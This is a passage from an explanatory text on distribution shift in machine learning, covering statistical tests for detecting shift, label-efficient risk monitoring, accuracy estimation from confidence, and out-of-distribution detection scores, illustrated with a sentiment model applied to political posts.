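Even without memorised labels, it's difficult to say which texts are out-of-distribution for a language model. The film-review model's training distribution is one archive of reviews. But few people outside the companies that build large language models know what the training data contained, and nobody can write down its probability distribution. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) simply assumes that its test sets are out-of-distribution for the models it tests. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes that the term is less clear-cut for language than for other kinds of data, and instead studies how users' prompts change during deployment.

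Miller and colleagues faced a milder version of the problem with pretrained image networks. They still called the data for the specific task in-distribution and treated pretraining as something extra. This convention also works for a language model fine-tuned on film reviews, but not when an analyst prompts a model without fine-tuning it, because there is then no task data to call in-distribution.

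Even if a model's training is so broad that nobody can find a text foreign to it, the problem remains, because the mix of texts can still shift. Suppose a language model misjudges 3% of the texts in 99% of its training distribution and 30% of those in the remaining 1%, which consists of ironic posts about local politics. Its average error is about 3.3%, but an analyst who uses it only on those posts will see an error of 30%, even though the model had plenty of similar texts to learn from.

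Broad training changes the kind of problem. A model trained only on reviews had to extrapolate to answer questions about posts, and reweighting the reviews could not correct its answers. If the training data also include posts, the source and target differ mostly in their proportions of each. That difference is easier to handle, because adding examples of the underrepresented kind, or describing them in the prompt, can reduce the error.

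### Events after training

Texts about events that happened after a model's training ended are certain to be new, but most of their language is familiar. For example, the post "Join the fight to repeal this cruel, corrupt law" is easy to interpret whichever law it concerns, and a language model could label it correctly on the day the law passed.

Other posts can't be understood without facts that are missing from the text. Suppose that a state votes on a proposal called Measure 14, and that a "yes" vote would keep the law. A user writes, "Enough is enough. Yes on 14!" The angry tone and the word "enough" suggest opposition to the law, but the user wants to keep it. If the model's training ended before anyone proposed the measure, its training data can't show what a "yes" vote means. An identical post in another state could support repeal, because a "yes" on that state's Measure 14 could mean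 repeal.

A user can supply the missing fact, and for this post one sentence in the prompt is enough. The film-review model had no way to use such a sentence. Developers can also retrain a model on newer text. Both remedies work for changes that someone has noticed. If opponents of the law start using a phrase ironically halfway through the campaign, an analyst who wrote the prompt in the first week won't have mentioned it, and the model will keep labelling those posts by the old meaning.

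## Can a shift be detected without labels from the new domain?

The analyst whose prompt missed the ironic phrase could have fixed it with one sentence, but only after learning that something had changed. Unlabelled posts cost almost nothing to collect, so an alarm that needs nothing else would be very useful. Statisticians have built several. They compare a batch of new texts with a batch of old ones, or follow a stream of texts as it arrives. (Scores for single texts are a separate problem.)

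### A classifier that guesses the source

A two-sample test is a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Classical ones, such as the t-test, compare single numbers and don't work directly on texts. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, examine a version that does. It uses the kind of classifier with which Ben-David and colleagues estimated the distance between domains. Suppose a research group trained a model on posts from March and now applies it to posts from September. The test has five steps:

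1. Take 500 posts from each month and label each one "March" or "September". Nobody has to judge sentiment.
2. Shuffle the 1,000 posts and set 200 aside.
3. Train a classifier on the other 800 to predict the month.
4. Count how many of the 200 held-out posts it gets right.
5. Compare the count with chance, which would give about 100.

If the two months had the same distribution, no classifier could beat a coin toss on held-out posts. The share of right answers among n posts would then vary around 1/2 with a standard deviation of √(1/(4n)), or 0.0354 for 200 posts. If the classifier gets 130 right, its accuracy is 0.65, and

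z = (0.65 − 0.50) / 0.0354 = 4.2

Chance would produce a result this high less than once in 50,000 tests, so the two months differ. To see how, the analyst can read the posts that the classifier most confidently assigns to September, or look up the words with the largest weights, and may find a new slogan.

A weak result is harder to interpret. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, and the analyst accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the probability of detecting the difference is approximately

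Φ[ (ε√n − 0.82) / √(1/4 − ε²) ]

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. For a true accuracy of 55%, this gives only 41% with 200 held-out posts but 94% with 1,000. Holding out more posts leaves fewer for training, which lowers ε. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) therefore considers these tests unsuitable for small datasets, and adds that a count of right answers is a coarse statistic, which costs some power.

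The method can still work well on text. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared papers on different topics from a machine learning conference, such as deep learning and neuroscience, using 138 to 394 held-out examples per comparison. A small neural network detected the difference in essentially every trial. When both sets were papers on Bayesian methods, it raised a false alarm in 0.2% of trials.

### Average similarity

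Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does the same job without training a classifier. It needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two texts are. A common choice is e^(−D²/σ), where D is the distance between the lists of numbers that represent the two texts, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and very different ones are close to 0. Then

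MMD² = (average similarity of two source texts) + (average similarity of two target texts) − 2 × (average similarity of a source text and a target text)

For example, if the averages were 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40, the result would be 0.50 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.30. If both sets came from the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be near zero.

To test whether a value as high as 0.30 could arise by chance, a program pools the texts, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the value. If only 10 of 1,000 random splits give a value that high, the probability of getting one by chance is about 1%.

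MMD requires choosing a representation of the texts, and a poor choice can hide a real difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also object that its units are hard to interpret. Most people can understand "65% of posts are attributable to the right month" but not an MMD² of 0.30.

### The model's own outputs

The analyst could also compare the sentiment model's scores instead of the texts. Suppose the model gives a probability of "positive" below 0.3 to 20% of March posts and 45% of September posts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest such gap over all possible cut-offs. With 200 posts from each month, a gap above about 0.14 is significant at the 5% level, so a gap of 0.25 is clear evidence of a shift.

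This approach grew out of Lipton and colleagues' work on label shift. A model that labels 85% of positive posts and 10% of negative posts "positive" will label 47.5% of all posts "positive" if half of them are positive, but only about 29% if a quarter are. Under label shift, then, the share of posts it labels "positive" changes whenever the true share does, unless the model labels both kinds of post "positive" equally often.

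A test that compares the model's outputs misses any change that the model doesn't respond to. If the model gives the word "repeal" no weight, a surge in posts about repeal may leave the distribution of scores unchanged. This can be an advantage, since changes that don't affect any score are often harmless. But the test will also miss changes that the model should respond to, such as this one.

### A comparison of the tests

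In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared such tests on two collections of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). They changed the test set by adding noise, rotating and shifting images, making changes designed to fool the classifier, or removing some images of one class. In most cases they varied both the strength of the change and the share of images affected, from 10% to 100%. They then ran each test at the 5% significance level on samples of 10 to 10,000 target images. The table gives the share of shifts detected.

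| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Model's predicted labels only | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Domain classifier's accuracy | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not tested |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not tested |

The model's output probabilities, which anyone with a classifier already has, worked best overall for detecting shift. They worked even when the shift was nothing like label shift, which the theory doesn't explain. The domain classifier detected shift poorly with 100 images or fewer because it had to use half of them for training.

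Detection rates varied widely around these averages. When the target contained only zeros, some of them also rotated or shifted, the output test detected the change every time with 20 images. When the researchers only removed some of the zeros, it detected the change in 7% of cases with 200 images and 70% with 10,000. With 1,000 images, it detected 54% of shifts that affected a tenth of the images, compared with 84% of shifts that affected every image. A phrase that turns ironic in the middle of a campaign might affect one post in a hundred, so none of these tests is likely to detect it quickly.

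Rabanser and colleagues didn't test text, and the percentages depend on their mix of shifts. The ranking of the methods may well differ for posts.

### Harmless and harmful shifts

A two-sample test can detect a change in the data that doesn't make the model less accurate. In "Failing Loudly", researchers trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from angles between 0° and 175°, then tested it on photographs of the same objects taken from 180° to 355°. Two-sample tests detected the shift, but the classifier was about as accurate on the new views as on the old ones.

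Even the standard division of MNIST into training and test images, which researchers had always treated as random, contains a detectable shift. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a billion times, but the shift didn't affect accuracy.

With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose the month classifier correctly classifies 51% of 100,000 held-out posts. The z-score is 6.3, which is stronger evidence of a difference than 130 correct out of 200, although the two months are now nearly indistinguishable. A company that processes millions of posts and runs this test nightly would get an alarm every night. It should judge the size of the shift by the classifier's accuracy and ignore the significance.

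Even a large difference can be harmless, as it was for Volf and Simko's models that separated political texts from recipes and restaurant reviews. To check whether a difference is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling the target items that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target, then measuring the model's accuracy on them. This still requires some labels, though far fewer than a full evaluation. Because it tests the model on the strangest items in the batch, it will usually underestimate accuracy on the rest.

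### Watching the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should depend on the model's errors and be able to run continuously. The second requirement rules out simply repeating an ordinary test. If an analyst runs a 5% test on fresh data every week and nothing changes, the probability of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Requiring stronger evidence each week fixes this, but the usual corrections make the test slow to detect real changes.

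Their procedure has three parts:

- From labelled source data, calculate an upper limit on the model's source error.
- Each time true labels arrive from the target, update a lower limit on the model's average error there so far.
- Raise the alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

The lower limit comes from a confidence sequence. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of being correct at all sample sizes at once, from the first label onwards, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence limit has that chance only at one sample size fixed in advance. The analyst can therefore check the limit as often as they like, and the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

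In one test, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and monitored it on digits that they had blurred, shifted sideways or covered with a zigzag line. They set the alarm to tolerate a rise in error of up to ten percentage points. Only the sideways shift consistently raised the alarm, though to a human eye it is arguably the mildest of the three changes, so the images' appearance would have been a poor guide to which change would raise it.

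Unlike the two-sample tests, this method needs true labels for at least some of the target data, though they can arrive late. A bank gets such labels automatically when borrowers repay or default, but for political posts, people would have to keep labelling a random selection. The guarantee, however, needs no assumption about the type of shift. If the people labelling the posts judge support for repeal, the alarm also covers concept shift.

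It can still be slow, because it tracks the average error since monitoring began. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for the first 1,000 posts and 30% afterwards, and the alarm threshold is 17%. The running average doesn't pass 17% until about 540 posts after the change, and allowing for statistical uncertainty delays the alarm further. A related method in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) has a shorter expected delay when the increase in error is larger.

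### Monitoring with few labels or none

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted this procedure for use without target labels. They train a second model to predict where the first one will make large errors. The alarm tracks how often the second model's prediction exceeds a threshold.

The second model doesn't need to be very accurate, because it only has to separate inputs with large errors from inputs with small ones. In a test on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle rentals, the second models explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but still caught between 40% and 90% of the large errors. Usually no more than a quarter of the inputs they flagged were false alarms. The researchers created the shift by removing groups of inputs from the first model's training data and bringing them back later, so the test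 only covered changes in the inputs, not changes in the right answer for a given input.

Amoukou and colleagues' guarantee against false alarms assumes that wrongly flagged inputs don't become more common after deployment. They don't claim that this always holds exactly, though they found only small violations in realistic settings. The assumption also doesn't prevent missed alarms. If opponents of a law start using a phrase ironically, the second model will still treat posts with that phrase as easy, and the alarm won't sound.

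In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) object that the assumptions behind label-free monitoring are hard to validate. They combine one true label with 15 unlabelled inputs at each step. Another model labels the unlabelled inputs, and they use the true labels to correct for that model's mistakes.

In a test with increasingly noisy photographs, the monitored model's average error passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels did so at about step 800. A label-free monitor never raised it. In a test with a language model that answered questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, and the same two methods raised the alarm at about steps 500 and 530.

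With one true label per step, using the unlabelled data reduced the number of labels needed by 30 to 40 out of several hundred, which is useful but modest. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, which many users would find too high. With a stricter limit, all the methods would have taken longer to detect a shift.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

An analyst who can't get any labels can use the model's average confidence to estimate its accuracy on the new texts, but this estimate is unreliable. Models are often overconfident, and even one that is well calibrated on source data (right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident) usually doesn't stay that way in a new domain.

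*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses confidence only to rank the texts. Suppose a model classifies 90% of source texts correctly. The analyst finds the confidence level that 90% of source texts exceed, say 0.75. If 70% of the target texts exceed 0.75, the method predicts an accuracy of 70%.

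They use a simple model of the data to explain why this might work. Each text has a real cue, which always points to the right label but varies in strength, and a shortcut, which usually agrees with it. The classifier uses both. When the cues agree, it is right and confident. When they conflict, its confidence is often low, and it is wrong if the real cue is weak. The analyst sets the confidence threshold so that the number of source texts below it equals the number of errors on the source texts. If conflicts become twice as common in the target, both numbers double, so the estimate is still correct. But if the real cues also become weaker, the method can overestimate accuracy.

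Garg and colleagues tested ATC on many datasets by comparing its estimated accuracy with the true accuracy. The table gives the average size of the gap in percentage points. The first two rows are text datasets and the others are image datasets. Both the average-confidence and ATC figures were computed after a standard recalibration on source data, and the ATC figures are for the version that uses the highest class probability.

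| Target data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| New photographs for ImageNet classes | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| New subtypes of familiar classes (Living-17) | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| New subtypes of familiar classes (Nonliving-26) | 29.9 | 20.1 |

In the last two rows, the classes stay the same but the target contains kinds of object missing from training. For example, a model might learn "dog" from terriers and then have to recognise greyhounds. ATC beat the other methods there too, but an estimate off by 20 points is of little use. The good result on Amazon reviews covers only a shift from some reviews to others.

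The repeal post shows how ATC could overestimate accuracy when the film-review model is moved to politics. The model's confidence was 0.91, so with a threshold of 0.75, ATC would count the post as correct. If angry supporters of repeal write most of the posts, the model will be confident about nearly all of them, and the estimated accuracy will be high however many supporters it miscounts.

### Ten methods on 29 datasets

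In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten methods of this kind, including ATC, on 29 target datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by predicted performance and by true accuracy, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the method put the models in exactly the right order. They counted a method as effective on a dataset if the correlation was above 0.7.

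ATC and Agreement were among the four best methods overall. Agreement is based on how often different models give the same answer to the same unlabelled input.

| Target data | What changed | ATC | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (photographs) | Artificial distortion | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| NICO++ (photographs) | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 of 10 |
| Amazon reviews | Data collection | 0.75 | 0.81 | 2 of 9 |
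| CivilComments | Demographic groups | 0.81 | 0.82 | 2 of 9 |
| iWildCam (wild animals) | Camera location | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 of 10 |
| CelebA (faces) | Demographic groups | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 of 10 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Demographic groups | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

Most methods did well on artificially distorted photographs, which earlier papers had mostly used as tests, but much worse on many natural shifts. NICO++ is an exception among the natural shifts. Yu and colleagues suggest that its background changes mainly alter the inputs without changing the correct label for a given input, which makes the shift close to pure covariate shift.

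The worst results came from datasets in which a shortcut fails for one group. In the CelebA training data, blond people are mostly women. Models learn this association and confidently label blond men as not blond. A method that treats confidence as a sign of accuracy will overestimate the accuracy of the models that rely most on this shortcut. The methods worked again when the researchers divided another dataset into groups without such a shortcut.

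A high rank correlation also doesn't show that the accuracy estimates are right, since a method that overestimates every model's accuracy by 20 points can still rank the models perfectly. Such a method helps an analyst choose between five sentiment models, but not decide whether the best one is good enough to publish. Garg and colleagues had found a similar gap on Amazon reviews when they used the rate of disagreement between two copies of a model as its error rate. The estimate was off by 18 points on average. Two copies trained on the same reviews often make the same mistakes, which this method doesn't count because the copies agree.

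### One batch of texts, two different accuracies

Unlabelled texts from the target domain aren't enough to determine a model's accuracy there, even for the simplest shifts. Suppose half the texts in the source domain are negative, and the word "grim" appears in 60% of negative texts and 10% of positive ones. A model that labels a text negative if it contains "grim" and positive otherwise is right 75% of the time in this domain. The share of texts containing "grim" is 35% in the source domain and 50% in the target domain.

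- If this is covariate shift, a text with "grim" is still negative 86% of the time, and a text without it is still positive 69% of the time. The model's accuracy is now 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.69, or 77%.
- If this is label shift, "grim" still appears in 60% of negative texts and 10% of positive ones. Half of all texts can only contain it if 80% of them are negative. The accuracy is now 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 66%.

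The same unlabelled texts are consistent with the model having improved slightly or become much worse. Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy in the target domain can be determined only if the source data, the unlabelled target texts and the assumptions about the shift together determine the correct target labels. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

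### Why concept shift leaves no trace

Concept shift is harder to detect, because the texts may not change at all. The proof, like the earlier one about adaptation, uses two scenarios that supply the same data. Suppose an analyst has a model that classifies tone perfectly, some source tweets labelled for tone, and some unlabelled tweets from the same collection. In one scenario, the analyst wants to know the tone of the new tweets, so nothing has shifted. In the other, the analyst wants to know each author's stance, so the correct labels have changed.

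1. The domain classifier, MMD, the output tests, ATC and every other label-free method use only the labelled source data, the model and the unlabelled target texts. These are identical in the two scenarios, so the result is too.
2. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time in the first scenario therefore raises the alarm 5% of the time in the second. It detects the shift no more often than it would by chance.
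3. An estimate of accuracy must also be the same in both. On the Kavanaugh tweets, the model would be right about tone 100% of the time and about stance 49% of the time. Whatever the estimate is, it must be wrong by at least 25 points in one of the two cases.

Arguably, meanings rarely change while everything else stays the same. If a party adopts an insult as its slogan, its supporters will use the word more often and next to different words, and a domain classifier may well detect this. That is a good reason to run the tests, but they detect the change in wording, and the size of that change doesn't show how many labels are now wrong. The word might become more common because the party adopted it, which would cause the model to make errors, or because its opponents are using the old insult more, which would not.

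An analyst could also have a large language model label the stance of each post and compare its labels with the sentiment model's. The proof does not apply here because the language model adds a new source of labels. The comparison is only as reliable as the language model's labels for these posts, and the analyst cannot check those without some labels from people.

| Change | Can unlabelled texts reveal it? | Can they show how much accuracy falls? |
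|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of text in new proportions (covariate shift) | Yes | Yes, if the analyst knows that this is the type of shift |
| New proportions of each label (label shift) | Yes | Yes, if the analyst knows that this is the type of shift |
| Texts unlike any in the source | Yes | No |
| A shortcut that stops working | Often, since the mix of cues changes | Sometimes, but not if the model is confidently wrong |
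| New meaning of the label or the words, with the same texts (concept shift) | No | No |

These results best support the view that the model answers the wrong question. That view predicts failures in which the texts look perfectly normal and the model is confident, and no label-free method can find those. The first two rows support the domain adaptation view fairly well, since its assumptions make it possible to calculate accuracy there, but the assumptions can't be confirmed from the texts. The poor results on CelebA fit the shortcut explanation, and the third row is another example of the extrapolation problem. The results provide little evidence for or against broad training, but the proof applies equally to a model trained on the whole web and one trained on film reviews.

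The tests add little for the original film-review model. A domain classifier would separate film reviews from posts about a law almost perfectly, but that difference is already obvious. The tests are more useful to someone who has a working model for political posts, has checked it against labels once, and wants to know when to check again.

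## Can a model tell which single inputs it was not trained for?

An alarm about a whole month of posts doesn't show which of them the model mislabelled. Most research on OOD detection therefore looks at one input at a time. A program scores how familiar each input is, and either declines to label those that score below a threshold or passes them to a person. With such a filter, a film-review model could label the reviews in a mixed archive and set the political posts aside. Most of these methods need no examples of unfamiliar inputs, so a developer can set the threshold using source data alone.

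### Measuring a detector

To test a detector, researchers mix source inputs with inputs from elsewhere and measure how well the score separates them. The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than a random strange one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three familiar reviews score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.70, and two strange posts score 0.95 and 0.60. The review scores higher in four of the six review-post pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

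The second measure is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR@95. The researcher sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then counts the share of strange inputs that it also accepts. If 95 of 100 reviews score above 0.75, and so do 60 of 100 posts, the FPR@95 is 60%. Lower is better, and guessing gives 95%. (Some papers do the reverse, setting the threshold to catch 95% of strange inputs and counting the familiar ones it wrongly rejects.)

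### Four familiarity scores

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score in 2017, which is the model's confidence. A classifier with K classes computes a number f for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. The score is the highest of them:

confidence(x) = max over k of e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K))

This assumes that the model will be unsure about inputs unlike its training data.

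Confidence depends only on the differences between the class numbers. If a two-class model gives 5 and 3 for one text, and 1 and −1 for another, its confidence is 0.88 for both. The energy score also uses their overall level:

familiarity(x) = log(e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K))

The energy is the negative of this familiarity score. The score is 5.13 for the first text and 1.13 for the second, so the first counts as more familiar. This assumes that familiar inputs produce larger numbers.

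Mahalanobis distance uses the model's features, the list of numbers z that the last hidden layer computes for an input. It measures how far z is from the average features μ_c of the nearest class c:

familiarity(x) = −min over c of (z − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much each feature varies in the training data and how the features vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, the distance is the sum of the squared gaps, each divided by that feature's variance. A gap of 3 adds 9 to the distance if the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 1 if it is 3. The method assumes that the features of each class form a compact cluster and that unfamiliar inputs fall outside every cluster.

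The last score is the likelihood of the text under a language model trained on source texts. For a text of T tokens, it is

familiarity(x) = exp[ (1/T) × Σ log p(token t, given the tokens before it) ]

A language model can score how strange a text is by taking the geometric mean of its token probabilities, with a lower score meaning a stranger text. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.22. Without the averaging, every long text would look strange, because each extra token lowers the product. The score needs no labels, but it works only if strange texts contain improbable wording.

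### High confidence far from the data

Confidence can increase as an input gets further from the training data. In the word-weight model from the introduction, a sum of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. Moving the input five times as far in the same direction raises the sum to 10 and the probability to 0.99995. The repeal post had a sum of −2.3 and a confidence of 0.91. A rant with five times as much of the same kind of language would have a sum of −11.5 and a confidence of 0.99999, even though few film reviews are that harsh.

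Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the same happens in ReLU networks. Their argument has four steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the class numbers are f(x) = Vx + a, where V has one row per class.
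2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. From some point on, αx stays in a single region for good.
3. In that region, each class number follows a straight line as α grows. If no two rows of V are identical, the slopes differ for almost every x, so the leading class pulls ahead in proportion to α.
4. The softmax probability of the leading class therefore approaches 1.

The condition on V is mild, since two identical rows would be very unlikely in a normally trained network. The condition that inputs can grow without limit matters more. Pixel values and the entries of a word-presence vector lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images or bags of words. It also doesn't cover transformers such as BERT, which contain other kinds of operation. The theorem shows that the design of ReLU networks doesn't prevent extreme confidence, but not how often realistic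 inputs cause it. The drift towards an average answer that Kang and colleagues found suggests that many strange inputs make models less confident instead.

A common treatment for overconfidence is to divide all the class scores by a constant before applying softmax. This doesn't solve the problem, because if the constant is 10, an input that moves ten times as far still reaches the same confidence. Hein and colleagues compare ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose class scores are sums of bumps centred on the training inputs. Far from all the bumps, every class score is close to zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

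Training ordinary networks to give all classes equal probability on images of random noise, which made up half of each training batch, lowered their confidence on noise and on images from unrelated collections. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), proves that adding a suitable extra class prevents confidence from becoming arbitrarily high on inputs far from the training data.

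### New classes and new styles in text

Arora, Huang and He (2021) found in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* that different scores suit different kinds of out-of-distribution text. They divide a text's features into semantic ones, which are related to the label, and background ones, which are not. A background shift occurs in a move from film reviews to book reviews, where "movie" is replaced by "book" but "best" and "beautifully" still indicate praise. A semantic shift occurs when texts belong to a class that was missing from training, as when a flight-booking system gets a request for meal vouchers.

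The division predicts which score will work. If the background features b and the semantic features s are independent, Bayes' rule gives

P(y|x) ∝ P(b|y) P(s|y) P(y) ∝ P(s|y) P(y)

The probability of the background features given the label, P(b|y), is the same for every label, so it cancels out when an ideal classifier computes the probability of each label. The classifier's confidence therefore stays the same however much the background changes. The likelihood of the text depends on both the background features and the features that distinguish the labels.

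To test this, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for the confidence score and GPT-2, a language model of similar size, for the likelihood score. They used 14 pairs of datasets, 12 with a change of domain and two with new classes. The table gives some of the AUROC values, along with the classifier's accuracy.

| Training texts | Strange texts | Likelihood | Confidence | Accuracy on familiar texts | Accuracy on strange texts |
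|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | 0.98 | 0.66 | 93.8% | 92.0% |
| Short film reviews | Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.99 | 0.58 | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| Long film reviews | Business reviews (Yelp) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| Five kinds of news | 36 other kinds of news | 0.60 | 0.79 | | |
| Four kinds of Wikipedia article | Ten other kinds | 0.75 | 0.89 | | |

Likelihood did better than confidence on 11 of the 12 changes of domain, but confidence did better on both sets of new classes. Two sets are weak evidence for the second finding, though a simulation and a further test with varying numbers of news classes supported it.

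The second row also shows why a low AUROC can be harmless. The classifier was slightly more accurate on business reviews than on film reviews, so its confidence was justified, and a detector that rejected the business reviews would have discarded correct labels.

Likelihood and confidence both worked poorly on texts that researchers had built to be difficult. When annotators changed a few words in film reviews to reverse the verdict, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.54 and confidence 0.64. When researchers added "and true is true" five times to each text, the AUROC for likelihood was 0.20, so the language model usually gave the altered texts a higher likelihood than the originals. A post that repeats a slogan might also get a higher likelihood.

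None of these tests used political text, but the scheme suggests how a film-review model would fare on it. Political posts differ greatly in style from film reviews, so a likelihood test should flag almost all of them, including those the model labels correctly. Posts that take no side are a new class, since nearly every review has a verdict, and a confidence filter might flag some of them. The repeal post is instead a case of concept shift. Its cues and labels are familiar, so a confidence filter would probably not flag it.

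### Domain feature collapse

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why a narrow model in particular should be bad at recognizing inputs it was not trained for. All of the model's training data come from one domain, so information about the domain doesn't help with the task, and training discards it. For example, a model doesn't need to know that a picture is an X-ray to decide which disease it shows, but a detector needs that information to reject a photograph of a cat.

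In the word-weight model, for example, "film" and "actor" have weights close to zero because they are about equally common in positive and negative reviews. The sum for a text is therefore almost the same whether or not it mentions a film.

Their proof treats each input as two independent parts, domain features x_d and class features x_y. It assumes that training finds the representation z that minimizes

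I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β is a constant. The first term penalizes a representation for keeping information about the input, and the second rewards it for information about the label. Every representation that keeps all the information about the label gets the same reward, so the best of them is the one that keeps the least of anything else. In a single domain, x_d reveals nothing about y. Keeping it adds to the penalty without adding to the reward, so the best representation has I(x_d; z) = 0.

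Each assumption limits where the result applies. Ordinary training minimizes classification errors without explicitly penalizing a network for keeping extra information, and Yang and colleagues accept that real networks may not compress fully. The independence assumption is also doubtful for text, since a word like "hackneyed" suggests both that a text is a review of writing and that it is a complaint.

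For partial compression they use Fano's inequality. If the two domains are equally common and z contains I bits of information about which one an input came from, the error rate P of any detector that uses z satisfies

−P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) ≥ 1 − I

With half a bit, the detector must be wrong at least 11% of the time.

They ran experiments on 11 image collections, each from a single domain, such as satellite pictures, playing cards or slides of colon tissue. They held out a third of the classes in each collection as new classes within the domain, and used handwritten digits, street numbers, everyday photographs and other images as foreign domains. The table gives the average FPR@95 for a fine-tuned network, excluding a collection of rock photographs whose results differed.

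| Detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Energy | 65.3% | 41.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Distance in pretrained features only | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Domain filter, then distance in fine-tuned features | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The colon network's confidence score let through 38% of handwritten digits, which look nothing like tissue. The domain filter in the last row remedies this by using a separate network, DINOv2, pretrained on a very wide range of images and kept with its weights unchanged. The filter measures the distance in DINOv2's features between a new image and its nearest neighbours among the training images, and rejects the image if that distance is greater than it is for 99% of the training images. Images that pass go to an ordinary detector that uses the fine-tuned network's features.

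The filter rejects about 1% of good images by design. It also depends on clean training data. The rock collection included oddities such as a marble countertop, which pushed the threshold so high that the filtered detector still accepted 52.5% of foreign images. Setting the threshold to accept 98% of training images instead of 99% reduced this to 27.9%.

The experiments support the remedy better than the explanation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure I(x_d; z), and they can't infer that it is low from poor detection. Fano's inequality shows only that accurate detection requires information about the domain, and detection can also fail when the information is present but the score doesn't use it. On slides of kidney tissue, the confidence score accepted 76.6% of images from other domains, while Mahalanobis distance accepted 3.8% using features from the same fine-tuned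 network. Those features must have kept a good deal of information about the domain, so the weakness in that case was mostly in the confidence score.

These experiments included no text collections, but earlier work on text supports the same conclusion. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, compared pretrained language models with fine-tuned versions on eight pairs of text datasets. When the domain changed, distance in the feature space of the models without fine-tuning detected the shift almost perfectly, in many cases with an FPR@95 of 0%. This is consistent with the broad-training view, because the information that separates domains comes from training on many of them.

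### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

A detector that perfectly recognised foreign texts would still not tell a user which labels to trust. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, and argues that a monitor should flag whatever falls outside it. Two models trained on the same data have different scopes, so they need different monitors. For a film-review model used to find out what authors support, the two goals divide texts differently:

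| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Film review | A plain rave | A sarcastic rave |
| Political post | "An excellent law" | The repeal post |

An OOD detector should flag the bottom row, but the user wants to catch the right-hand column.

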